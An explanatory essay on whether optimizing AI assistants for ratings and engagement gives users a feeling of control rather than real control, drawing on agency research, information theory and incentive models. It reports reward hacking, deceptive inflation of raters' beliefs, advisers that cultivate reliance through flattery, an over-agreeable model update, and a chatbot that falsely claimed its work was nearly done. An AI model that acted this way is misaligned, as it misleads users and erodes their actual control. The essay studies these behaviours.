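# Optimizing AI systems for user satisfaction and the illusion of control

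## Felt control, actual control and what AI systems are optimized for

Companies that build AI systems use people's responses to decide which behaviour to reinforce. These responses include ratings of answers, choices between two replies, and how long people keep using the system. Some critics argue that this process favours systems that make users feel in charge, whether or not users' choices have much effect on what happens. The argument depends on a distinction between felt control and actual control, which psychologists and information theorists were studying well before chatbots were trained on user ratings.

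Office thermostats show that people can feel in control without having any control. In 2003 ACHR News, a heating and cooling trade paper, printed a recollection from Greg Perakes, an instructor in Tennessee, about an employee at a shop where he had worked who always complained of being hot. Perakes and his colleagues put up a thermostat for her and ran a live air line to it, but the outlet tube ended inside a beam, so the thermostat controlled nothing. When she turned the dial she heard air hissing, and by Perakes's account "she felt in control" and never complained again. Of 70 people who answered an informal poll on the paper's website, 51 had installed a dummy thermostat, though such a poll probably attracts people with a story to tell. The paper also offered a physiological explanation, which is that a worker who feels hot starts to sweat, fetches a cold drink, closes the curtains, and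 then credits the dial when the discomfort passes. So the employee may have become more comfortable, but not because of the dial. Engineers call such devices placebo controls, and they are common. New York's transport department told CNN that only about 100 of the city's 1,000 crosswalk buttons work.

### Felt control and how psychologists measure it

Felt control is how far a person believes or senses that their choices determine what happens. This covers two experiences that psychologists distinguish. In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, Moore (2016) describes a feeling of agency, which accompanies voluntary action while the person is thinking about something else, and a judgement of agency, an explicit conclusion about who or what caused an outcome. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone alone in a room whose action has a surprising effect may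 not feel that they caused it but still conclude that they did, because nobody else could have.

Researchers usually measure the feeling of agency indirectly, through an effect called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, a tone follows a fraction of a second later, and the participant estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when they did not cause the movement or the tone, and researchers take the amount of shortening as a sign of the feeling of agency. They measure the judgement of agency by asking participants directly. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* gives two typical questions, which are whether the participant controlled an object on the screen (yes or no) and how much control they felt over its motion (from 1 to 7).

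In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both methods to study people giving orders to a computer. In their second experiment, which had 47 participants after exclusions, a person pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. In some rounds the person chose the direction with the arrow keys, and in others they pressed the space bar and the direction was random. Compared with what the length of the delay alone would predict, participants underestimated the time between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement by about 31. Errors corrected in this way average near zero by construction, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.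 Binding therefore appeared for the computer's immediate response but not for the result the person wanted, and choosing the direction made no difference to it. Choice did affect the ratings. People mostly judged that they had caused the movement after using the arrow keys and mostly judged that they had not after pressing the space bar, so in this set-up their considered judgement was closer to the facts than the feeling was.

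Both methods have known weaknesses. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, call binding a debated proxy because it tracks people's ratings in some studies but has a weak link to them, or none, in others. In their four experiments, binding shrank as people learned a task under some forms of feedback, although better performance generally goes with higher ratings of control. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no correlation between binding and scores on an agency questionnaire, and *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found one only at the shortest of three delays. The problem with ratings is that participants who notice the experimenter varying something tend to vary their answers to match.

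Ratings are nearly the only way to measure how much control people feel they have when using an AI assistant, because binding experiments use delays of around a second or less, while the consequences of a conversation may arrive over minutes or weeks. *Perceived control and immersion in AI chatbot interaction* defines perceived control as a user's subjective judgement about whether their actions have predictable effects. A high rating is therefore good evidence of felt control, but Adenuga and Dodge (2023) point out in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* that it is only a proxy for the agency a person actually has.

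### Actual control as a counterfactual

Actual control is how much outcomes would change, in the direction the person wants, if the person chose differently. Testing for it means changing only the choice and comparing the results. If the employee had turned her dial down instead of up, the shop would have stayed at the same temperature, so she had no actual control over it.

A good result after an action proves little unless it is compared with what happens without the action. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* explains that laboratory studies of control count how often the outcome did and did not follow an action, and how often it did and did not occur without one. Researchers can use these counts to calculate the chance of the outcome with the action minus its chance without it. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes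 an older experiment by Shanks and Dickinson in which a button press produced the outcome 85% of the time for every group, while the chance of the same outcome without a press differed between groups. If that chance is also 85%, pressing the button achieves nothing. Participants' ratings of control varied with the difference between the two chances, so people have some sense of actual control when they can see what happens both with and without the action. The study was small, with four judgement trials per person. Users of an AI assistant seldom see what would have happened if they had asked for something else or not asked.

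*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability both to set plausibly attainable goals and to reliably achieve them. By that definition, a person who gets everything they ask for but can no longer work out what to ask for has lost some control.

### Measuring control in bits

Information theory offers a way to put felt and actual control on one scale. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treat the path from an agent's actions to what the agent later observes as a communication channel, and define empowerment as the most information that the channel can carry. For a single step the formula is

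C = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the state of the world that follows, and I(A;S′) is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) over the available actions, so empowerment measures what a person could bring about, not what they habitually do. If each of two actions reliably produces its own distinct result, empowerment is 1 bit, and with four such actions it is 2 bits. If nothing the person does makes a perceptible difference, it is zero. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment by intervention, as in the counterfactual test. If an employee always turns the dial down in the evening, when the building cools anyway, the dial setting and temperature will be strongly correlated, but the employee will still have no empowerment.

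The calculation needs the probability of each result given each action, and those probabilities can come from the world or from someone's beliefs about it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, note that an agent with a poor model of its surroundings will misjudge its own empowerment. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the figure calculated from the agent's beliefs subjective empowerment and the figure calculated from the true probabilities objective empowerment. The two converge as the beliefs become more accurate. The control gap is felt control minus actual control for the same person and outcome. Measured in bits, it is subjective minus objective empowerment.

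Take a switch with two positions, each meant to produce one of two outcomes. The user believes that the chosen outcome follows 90% of the time. In fact it follows 60% of the time, and the opposite outcome follows otherwise. For a symmetrical switch like this the maximum falls at an even mix of the two positions, and the formula reduces to

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of getting the chosen outcome.

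| | As the user believes | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen outcome follows | 90% | 60% |
| Difference the choice makes to that chance | 80 points | 20 points |
| Empowerment | 0.531 bits | 0.029 bits |

The gap is about 0.50 bits, so the user lacks nearly all of the control they believe they have. The user has a quarter of the influence they think they have when it is measured in percentage points above 50%, but only about an eighteenth in bits, because near even odds the capacity shrinks with the square of the distance from 50%. Comparisons across products should therefore report both units. The example also suggests that a gap is more likely to last where results are slow, ambiguous or hard to count, as with room temperature. With a 60% switch, ten presses yield nine or more successes only about 5% of the time, so a user who kept count would soon grow suspicious.

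Subjective empowerment is calculated from a person's beliefs and may not match the control they report feeling. *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* describes an experiment that separated the control players reported in a simple game from a mutual-information measure of this kind.

Measuring empowerment in bits also doesn't capture whether the reachable outcomes matter to the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with a robot assistant and a human who has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. Under one policy, the robot blocks all four goals but lets the human flip seven toggles unrelated to them. Under the other, it freezes the toggles and lets the human reach whichever goal they have. The first policy scores 9 bits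 and the second about 3.7, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the first.

Measuring empowerment in bits also doesn't show whether a person can find the action that leads where they want to go. Suppose somebody crosses the wires of a perfect switch, so that each position always produces the other's outcome. The position still completely determines the result, so actual empowerment is 1 bit. Subjective empowerment is also 1 bit for a user who trusts the labels. The gap in bits is zero, but the user gets the wrong result every time until they discover the crossing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version for the information that outcomes carry about a person's goal. Swapping which goal leads to which outcome leaves that information unchanged, but can reduce the chance of attaining each goal to zero. They discuss an alternative measure, which is the probability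 that a person would reach each goal they might hold if they pursued it. This is closer to actual control as defined above, but it requires a list of goals.

### How approval and engagement reach the product

The signals developers collect from users don't directly measure any of these quantities. Approval signals are expressed judgements of a system, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a preference between two answers. Engagement signals are records of how people use the system, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits.

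An approval signal typically changes an AI system's behaviour in three steps. First, the developer shows users or paid raters two answers to the same request and records which one they prefer. Second, the developer uses many such comparisons to train a separate preference model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them predicts which answer people chose. The usual formula gives the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%. The third step is reinforcement learning, in which the AI system writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No person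 reads most of the answers at this stage, so the system is learning from predicted approval. Some developers skip the preference model and train the AI system directly on the comparisons, which changes the training method more than what the system is optimized for.

Engagement signals often influence AI systems through A/B tests. A company gives a new version to a random share of its users, leaves the rest on the old one, compares figures such as return visits over some days or weeks, and keeps the version that did better. A company that runs hundreds of these tests and keeps the winners is optimizing its product for those figures, even though the tests themselves don't retrain the model. It can also turn the figures into a reward and train the model on them.

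Perakes's thermostat would have done well by any of these standards. The employee was pleased with it, she could use it whenever she wanted, and complaints fell to zero. As long as she stayed content, the records would look the same whether the pipe was working or dead. In ordinary use, though, approval and engagement probably carry some information about actual control, since people who get what they came for tend to be pleased and to come back.

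Optimizing a measure can weaken its link to the goal it tracks. This is called the Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms in a 2018 paper. In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest-rated answers partly means picking those whose raters were in a good mood. In the extremal form, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails far outside it. For example, warmer answers may be more helpful among typical ones, while the warmest answer a system can produce is mere flattery. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not bring about the goal. Users who get their way return more often, but a daily reminder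 that makes them return does not help them get their way. In the adversarial form, someone with their own aims learns to produce the measure, as when a team whose bonus depends on ratings asks for them only after easy requests.

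## The case that optimizing for satisfaction manufactures felt control

The Goodhart effect is a reason to expect approval and actual control to diverge once developers optimize for approval, but it doesn't establish what users would get instead of control. A more specific argument, with five premises, is that they would get the feeling of control.

1. People reward systems that make them feel in control, by rating those systems higher or returning to them more often.
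2. A system can raise the feeling without raising actual control.
3. Raising the feeling on its own often costs less than giving people actual control.
4. Optimization selects whichever way of raising the reward costs least.
5. Users do not notice the difference soon enough to correct it through their ratings or by leaving.

If all five premises hold, tuning a system on approval or engagement will widen its control gap. Nobody has to intend this, because a designer who sincerely wants to help and keeps whichever version users rate highest ends up with the same product as a cynical one. But the conclusion depends on every premise, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion only about 33%. Each premise probably holds for some products and fails for others, so the argument is more plausible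 as an account of particular features than of AI systems in general.

### Evidence for the premises about users

Survey evidence modestly supports the claim that people reward feeling in control. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users, about 70% of them students, to rate their satisfaction and their sense of control on five-point scales. Satisfaction averaged 4.22 and perceived control 3.33. Users who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied, but differences in felt control accounted for about a tenth of the differences in satisfaction (r = 0.32). A developer who optimizes for satisfaction therefore has many other ways to raise it.

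The same survey also fits poorly with the argument's conclusion. Chatbot companies had been tuning their products on user feedback for years by then. If that tuning were manufacturing felt control on a large scale, frequent users should report a lot of it, but only 45% chose one of the top two ratings for control, while 78% averaged 4 or more for satisfaction. A defender of the argument could reply that actual control, which Pyae did not measure, may be lower still. A one-time survey also can't show whether feeling in control makes people satisfied or whether good results lead people to report both. Experiments that change how much control people feel and record their ratings or return visits would test the premise more directly.

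Dummy thermostats show that people can feel in control when they are not. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a 2023 paper, makes the best-developed argument that this applies to AI. A common standard for safe AI is that people would judge a system's actions and recommendations consistent with their own intentions and goals. The paper objects that AI systems can reshape those intentions. Suppose an assistant gradually steers someone who wanted to write a novel towards writing short posts. If the person now wants to write posts, they will see that the assistant's help matches their goal and feel that they were in charge throughout. The paper argues that the sense of agency is therefore an unreliable measure of a person's agency, that a system can exploit this sense, and that people have no biological or psychological mechanism that protects them from this kind of loss. It also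 demonstrates agency loss in simple simulations where the software recommending actions uses temporal-difference learning, revising its estimates of future reward after each step.

The paper's remedy is to evaluate in advance how an interaction will affect a person's future agency, and to have AI systems increasingly do that evaluation instead of humans. A later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position* (2024), argues that even truthful systems are insufficient if they are aligned only to human intent, and that developers may need to optimize separately for people's long-term agency. Relying on AI evaluations is a problem because people who can't trust their own sense of control are poorly placed to check a system's assessment of how much control they have. The paper could still be right about the problem even if this remedy fails.

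For current products, the most relevant evidence comes from experiments with settings that do nothing, confirmation steps, and chatbots that agree with the user. Confirmation steps give people some control, but perhaps not the control they think they have. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that when an assistant acts on a user's behalf, keeping the final choice over whether to use something the AI has produced does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out. For example, a person who approves a finished script that they can't read decides whether it runs, but not what it does.

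The claim that the feeling of control takes less work to provide than real control rests mostly on engineering common sense. To give users real control over how cautious an assistant is with their files, a developer has to train the model to respect the setting across a huge variety of requests, test it, and repeat the work for each new model. A slider that changes nothing takes much less work, and a reply that begins by promising to do everything the user's way takes even less. Where the software already responds to the user's choice, as with a volume control, faking the effect would be extra work. So the claim is most plausible for controls over behaviour that is hard to specify or verify. The best evidence would be developers' records of what each feature cost and how it affected ratings, but companies have little reason to publish them.

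### Why effort goes to the cheaper feature

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and pay for it. Their answer relies on most jobs having several parts, some easier to measure than others. In their main model, the worker's costs depend only on the total attention given to all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. The case for rewarding one task therefore gets weaker as the competing tasks get harder to measure, and the best contract can be a flat wage.

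Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In AI, felt control is like the test score because users can report it soon after using a product, while actual control, like curiosity, is much harder to measure.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A designer has 10 units of effort. One unit of actual control takes 5 units of effort and adds 1 to felt control. One unit of cosmetic control, meaning a feature that affects only the feeling of control, takes 1 unit of effort and adds 0.5 to felt control.

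| | All effort on actual control | Effort split equally | All effort on cosmetic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Actual control | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Control gap | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

A designer who maximizes felt control will put all effort into cosmetic features, because each unit of effort adds 0.5 to felt control there and only 0.2 elsewhere. If a share s of users see through the cosmetic features and get no feeling of control from them, each unit of cosmetic effort adds 0.5(1 − s), which equals 0.2 when s is 0.6. The designer will therefore still choose cosmetic features as long as fewer than 60% of users see through them.

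That figure assumes that users who see through a feature neither gain nor lose felt control. If instead each of them loses as much felt control as the feature would have given them, cosmetic effort adds 0.5(1 − 2s) and the break-even point falls to 30%. The example also assumes that ratings depend only on felt control. If users also reward the results of actual control, by an amount v for each unit, the all-actual plan earns 2 + 2v while the all-cosmetic plan still earns 5, so the all-actual plan earns more once v is above 1.5. How users react to discovering a fake and how much they reward results affect the outcome at least as much as the relative effort that actual and cosmetic control require.

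The choice is all-or-nothing because the model assumes linear returns, so the tenth cosmetic feature adds as much as the first. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI training with diminishing returns. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which the developer evaluates. The system responds partly to the evaluation's weights, with strength λ, and partly to the weights the developer actually intends, with strength 1 − λ. They prove that the unevaluated qualities get less effort than under the ideal division of the same budget, as long as both divisions give them some effort.

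For instance, suppose felt and actual control matter equally, only felt control enters the evaluation, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is one half and the evaluation gives felt control its true weight of 1, the effective weights are 1 for felt control and 0.5 for actual control. Because of the square roots, effort is best divided in proportion to the squares of these weights, or 4 to 1. Actual control then gets 2 of the 10 units of effort instead of the ideal 5.

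The theorem compares a system with the ideal use of the same budget, not with the system users had before. If the budget in this example tripled to 30 units, actual control would receive 6, which is more than the ideal division of the old budget gave it. So users could gain actual control every year and the theorem would still hold. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. Better instruction-following, for example, probably raises both felt and actual control. They note that this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it unless the measured qualities track the unmeasured ones perfectly.

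Their argument against using a single overall score seems too strong. They say it couldn't solve the problem because one number carries too little information about many qualities. But a single score that weighted every quality as the user does would produce the ideal division, because maximizing the score would be the same as serving the user. In this model, a thumbs-up is harmful only if it omits or misweights something that matters to the user.

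Wang and Huang expect the omissions to grow as AI systems use more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 20 tools give 210. If a developer doubled the qualities covered from 20 to 40 as the tools increased from 10 to 20, coverage would still fall from 36% to 19%. This matters for control because an assistant that sends messages and edits files does much of its work out of the user's sight. Wang and Huang predict that the same model should do worse on unevaluated qualities when it has more tools, but they leave the experiment to others.

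Some theory also supports the remaining premise, that users do not notice in time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that training on feedback from people who see only part of what a system did can reward the system for making them overestimate how well things went, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. It proves that when the behaviour that scores best with these raters differs from the truly best behaviour, the highest-scoring system must either inflate the raters' beliefs, give up real performance to correct their underestimates, or both. Users who rate a reply within seconds are in a similar position, since they haven't yet seen its consequences. However, the theorem describes the system that scores best, and real training may stop well short of producing it. The most direct evidence on how long the mistake lasts comes from studies that ask people to rate the same advice again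 once they know how it turned out.

### An adviser whose approval grows with reliance

In the effort example, users are as easy to please on the hundredth day as on the first, but using a system every day may change how easy they are to please. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that can only talk and whose reward is the user's approval of each message. In its example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows them turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still has the same goals but is no longer in the habit of overruling the assistant.

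The first equation describes what happens in each round:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the user's task, m is the adviser's message, and ε is reliance, the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. T₀ gives the probability of each next state if the user acts as they would have without the message, and D gives it if the user follows the message. If ε is 0.2, the user follows the advice in one round out of five on average.

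The second equation describes how reliance changes:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

Each round, reliance (ε) fades by a fraction δ and grows by η(1 − ε), so growth slows as reliance approaches 1. The value of η depends on the message and is high for flattering or dependence-building ones. If reliance is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, reliance in the next round is 0.19 + 0.08, or 0.27. An adviser that kept sending such messages would push reliance towards η/(η + δ), which is about 0.67 with these values.

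The adviser's reward in each round is q(m) + αε, where q(m) is the approval that the message earns through its content and αε is the extra approval that comes from reliance. Oberman includes the second term on the grounds that a user who already defers to the adviser second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher. The adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible, which earns the highest q but builds no reliance, or cultivate reliance, which earns c less now but raises ε.

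Whether cultivating pays depends on how much later approval counts. Let γ be the weight of the next round's approval relative to this round's, so that approval two rounds ahead has weight γ², and so on. One cultivating message to a user with no reliance costs c. It adds αη to approval in the next round, and that addition shrinks by the fraction δ in every round afterwards. The weighted additions sum to γαη/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). Setting the sum equal to c and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

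γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An adviser does best by always answering if γ is at or below γ*, and by doing some cultivation if γ is above it. The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If reliance adds nothing to approval and never fades, γ* is 1 and no amount of patience makes cultivation worthwhile. If cultivation requires no sacrifice, γ* is 0 and even the most short-sighted adviser has no reason to avoid it.

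In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, so γ* is about 0.909. He sets γ to 0.95, so approval 14 rounds ahead counts for about half as much as approval now. He then divides the relationship into separate sessions, with reliance reset to zero at the start of each. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round has 14 rounds left to produce a weighted gain of 0.0973, which is slightly less than the immediate loss, c, of 0.1. Later messages have fewer rounds left and gain less, so cultivation is never worthwhile. In a 16-round session, the first message gains 0.1020, which makes cultivation worthwhile. Limiting session length is therefore a possible remedy.

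The switch between 15 and 16 rounds is sharp, but its immediate effect is tiny. In the 16-round session, the best plan contains one cultivating message, in the first round. That message raises reliance from zero to 1% and adds about 0.002 to a weighted total of about 11.2. Noise in any realistic training process would hide a difference this small. The effect becomes large only when the relationship continues without resets. The figures below come from Oberman's formulas and use the same values of α, c and η.

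| Weight on the next round (γ) | Rounds the adviser spends cultivating | Reliance when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |

In Oberman's example, the user chooses in each round between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't. Left alone, they would always choose the hard one. Both the helpful answers and the cultivating messages direct them to the easy task. At 47% reliance, the user does the valued task in only 53% of rounds, although their goals haven't changed.

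The value of γ depends on what a developer rewards. A preference model that scores one reply at a time gives no weight to later rounds, so γ is zero and Oberman's incentive disappears. If a company instead selects versions by return visits over several weeks, γ is positive even if no system plans ahead, because versions that build reliance early tend to get more return visits later. The model also assumes that cultivation lowers approval at first. If flattery pleases people immediately, c is zero or negative, and single-reply ratings are enough to encourage it.

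### How well the model's assumptions hold up

The whole model depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval, which Oberman does not derive. With α at 1, the assumed effect is large, since going from no reliance to complete reliance adds as much approval as the best possible answer earns. If α were half as big, the threshold for γ would rise to about 0.952, so an adviser with γ at 0.95 would never cultivate.

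Pyae's survey offers mixed, indirect evidence. General trust in the chatbot's answers correlated with satisfaction at 0.50, which fits Oberman's assumption if trusting users are also the ones who defer. But Oberman's reason for the assumption was that reliant users second-guess less, and people who reported checking answers before acting on them were no less satisfied than others. That correlation was weakly positive (0.21) and close to zero by a rank-based measure. People who asked for revisions, corrected the chatbot or wanted to approve its actions were clearly more satisfied, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.48. This suggests that active users can be at least as pleased as passive ones, but it doesn't show that deferring lowers approval, because satisfied users may simply put more work into a tool that serves them well. Studies of how people rate conversations in which they hand over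 a decision would be better evidence for the size and sign of α.

The worked example also separates helpfulness from reliance more cleanly than real use does. In it, the most helpful answer builds no reliance, and reliance never depends on the quality of the advice. Yet the driver in Oberman's illustration stopped checking the directions because they were usually right. If good answers built reliance as fast as flattering ones, an adviser would gain nothing by giving up quality for reliance. Reliance would still grow, but through good advice, and some of it would be warranted. Oberman deliberately excludes the effect of quality on reliance because he wants results that hold however good or bad the advice is.

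The assumption that reliance does not fade matters too. With the same numbers and γ at 0.95, fading of 5% per round removes the incentive. If reliance fades by 10% or more per round, no adviser has an incentive to cultivate, however patient. Oberman chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from users, so the example shows that such an incentive can exist but not how common it is.

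The model also leaves out users who use advice to form their own plans. A driver who hears an unexpected instruction to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. The advice has changed the driver's route, but the driver has not followed it and may have gained control from the information. Oberman proves that a user who can reason this way is guaranteed at least as much control as one who can't, so his upper bounds on the loss of control overstate it for such users. At 100% reliance the difference vanishes, because the user's own plan never takes effect. He leaves open whether control declines steadily between zero and 100% reliance.

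Oberman's definition of power also differs from actual control. He measures what a person could guarantee themselves against the worst messages the adviser might send, whether or not it would send them. This follows the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will. If an adviser always recommends what the user would have chosen anyway, the user gets the valued task every time, and a different choice would have changed both the advice and the result. The user therefore has complete actual control for now, but the guarantee Oberman measures still falls as reliance rises, because the user could not resist if the adviser changed its behaviour.

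Most importantly for the argument about felt control, reliance is different from felt control, which may even fall as reliance rises. Didion and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a low level of computer assistance supported people's sense of agency, while a high level reduced it even when the assistance helped them reach their goals. If this holds for advice, Oberman's adviser would lower both felt and actual control, and the gap between them could widen, narrow or stay the same. The model also holds constant what the user wants and how well the user can manage alone. Oberman leaves changes in wants to future work, although the 2023 paper on agency depletion is mainly about how intentions are reshaped.

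### Turning it into a model of the control gap

A model of the control gap would need a separate variable for felt control. *When Your AIs Deceive You* has something similar, since it tracks how far raters overestimate what happened. The model would also need to apply the counterfactual test of actual control, so that relying on an adviser who follows the user's wishes does not automatically count as a loss of control. Approval would have to depend on felt control, and perhaps also on reliance. The model would have to let experience correct false beliefs.

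A simple version, which goes beyond Oberman's paper, keeps the form of his reliance equation:

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + κ(a − fₜ) + θ(mₜ)(1 − fₜ)

Here a is actual control, measured as the difference the user's choice makes to the chance of getting the result they want, and f is the difference the user believes it makes. The control gap is f − a. In each round, experience corrects a fraction κ of the error, and a cosmetic message pushes the belief upwards with strength θ. If the cosmetic messages continue and actual control stays the same, the gap settles at θ(1 − a)/(κ + θ). The faulty switch shifts the chance by 20 percentage points, but its user believes it shifts it by 80. For that belief to last, θ must be three times κ.

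If the reward is q(m) + αf, and a cosmetic message costs c in immediate approval, the patience threshold for a user who starts with an accurate belief is

γ* = c / (αθ(1 − a) + c(1 − κ))

This is Oberman's formula with two substitutions. Correction of a false belief replaces the fading of reliance, and the growth rate shrinks as actual control rises, because a user with more control has less to overestimate. With α = 1, c = 0.1, θ = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and a user who has no actual control, the incentive disappears once experience corrects about 5% of the error per round. With the same parameters but a user whose choice shifts the odds by 50 points, there is no incentive even if experience corrects none of the error.

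When the system can also give people more actual control, a high correction rate κ increases the reward for doing so, as well as reducing the reward for cosmetic features, because users who learn quickly credit real improvements sooner. κ is probably high for a setting whose effect appears on the screen immediately, and low for career or health advice, where results take months and have many other causes.

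## The case that satisfied users really have gained control

People who treat user satisfaction as a good guide to control can accept that users sometimes overestimate their control, but they think experience usually corrects them. In their view, most people like an AI system because it lets them do things they could not do before, such as reading a contract in a foreign language or writing a working program. A user who gets only reassurance still can't read the contract, and can cancel the subscription or easily switch to a rival chatbot. Flattery is therefore less likely to explain a year of monthly payments than a high rating given seconds after a reply.

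OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) applies this reasoning to the company's own product. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, because it believes people come back to something useful. It argues that those who get real help will want to keep subscribing, so "Our goals are aligned with yours." OpenAI also admits that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and says it withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. A defender could cite this as an example of correction, although the post does not attribute the withdrawal to cancellations.

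A month-long trial supports the idea that people find a friendly system less appealing over time if it isn't also more useful. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was about 4 points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed throughout, so these users did not mistake friendliness for help. Friendliness differs from a false impression of control, but a system can offer either without being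 more useful.

### What daily users say they have gained

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives the most detailed account of what satisfied users think they have gained. Between April and July 2025, the researchers studied 51 people: 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. The main participants all used a chatbot every day, usually ChatGPT. Each recorded a video diary of three noteworthy experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours. In each country, four participants gave a further interview alongside a friend or relative, who could contradict their account. Four people per country also joined remote follow-ups, where they could respond to the researchers' early interpretations.

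Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, a general feeling of being able to shape their lives. This is broader than feeling in control of a particular outcome. The researchers sorted the gains into five kinds (all participant names are pseudonyms).

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks | Liam photographed a broken door, and ChatGPT recognized the part he couldn't name |
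| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar structured his thinking through long philosophical conversations |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela used AI to regain her judgement when she was angry |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy analysed interviewers' personality profiles before meeting them |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and complex systems | Koh learned enough about autism to assess a son's clinicians |

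Many participants credited AI with concrete results. Charmaine, who used it to draft emails and prepare for meetings, credited it for her higher pay and her male colleagues' respect. Angela credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Lotte, a flight attendant, became a DJ. Valerie finished her work sooner and took two-hour lunches with colleagues. Sheilagh, an early-career musician, thought AI helped by reassuring her, which is also what critics of optimizing for satisfaction would expect.

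Even serious errors seldom changed how much these people used AI. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to prepare it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she believed that AI had helped her recognize spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult, and had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on an invented figure and laughed it off, saying he had never trusted the chatbot.

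People whose lives were unstable tended to report the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She described AI as her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister". Nathan, a teacher with close friends and many interests, used AI for paperwork and lesson planning. It made him more efficient but didn't change his view of what he could do in life. Confidence also mattered. Lila, who doubted her own abilities, got stuck revising emails with ChatGPT and blamed herself for the lost time. Isaac, who already felt in charge of his life, used AI often and reported no gain in agency.

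### Delegation as a use of control

A person who hands a task to an AI system has less say in how the task is done, but may not have lost any control they value. Few sailors today can find their position from the stars. They rely on satellite navigation, and if they choose a different harbour as their destination, they arrive there instead. By the counterfactual test, they still have actual control over where they go and have given up only one method of navigating. The same applies to Oberman's driver, who can no longer work out a route alone, as long as the directions lead where the driver wants to go.

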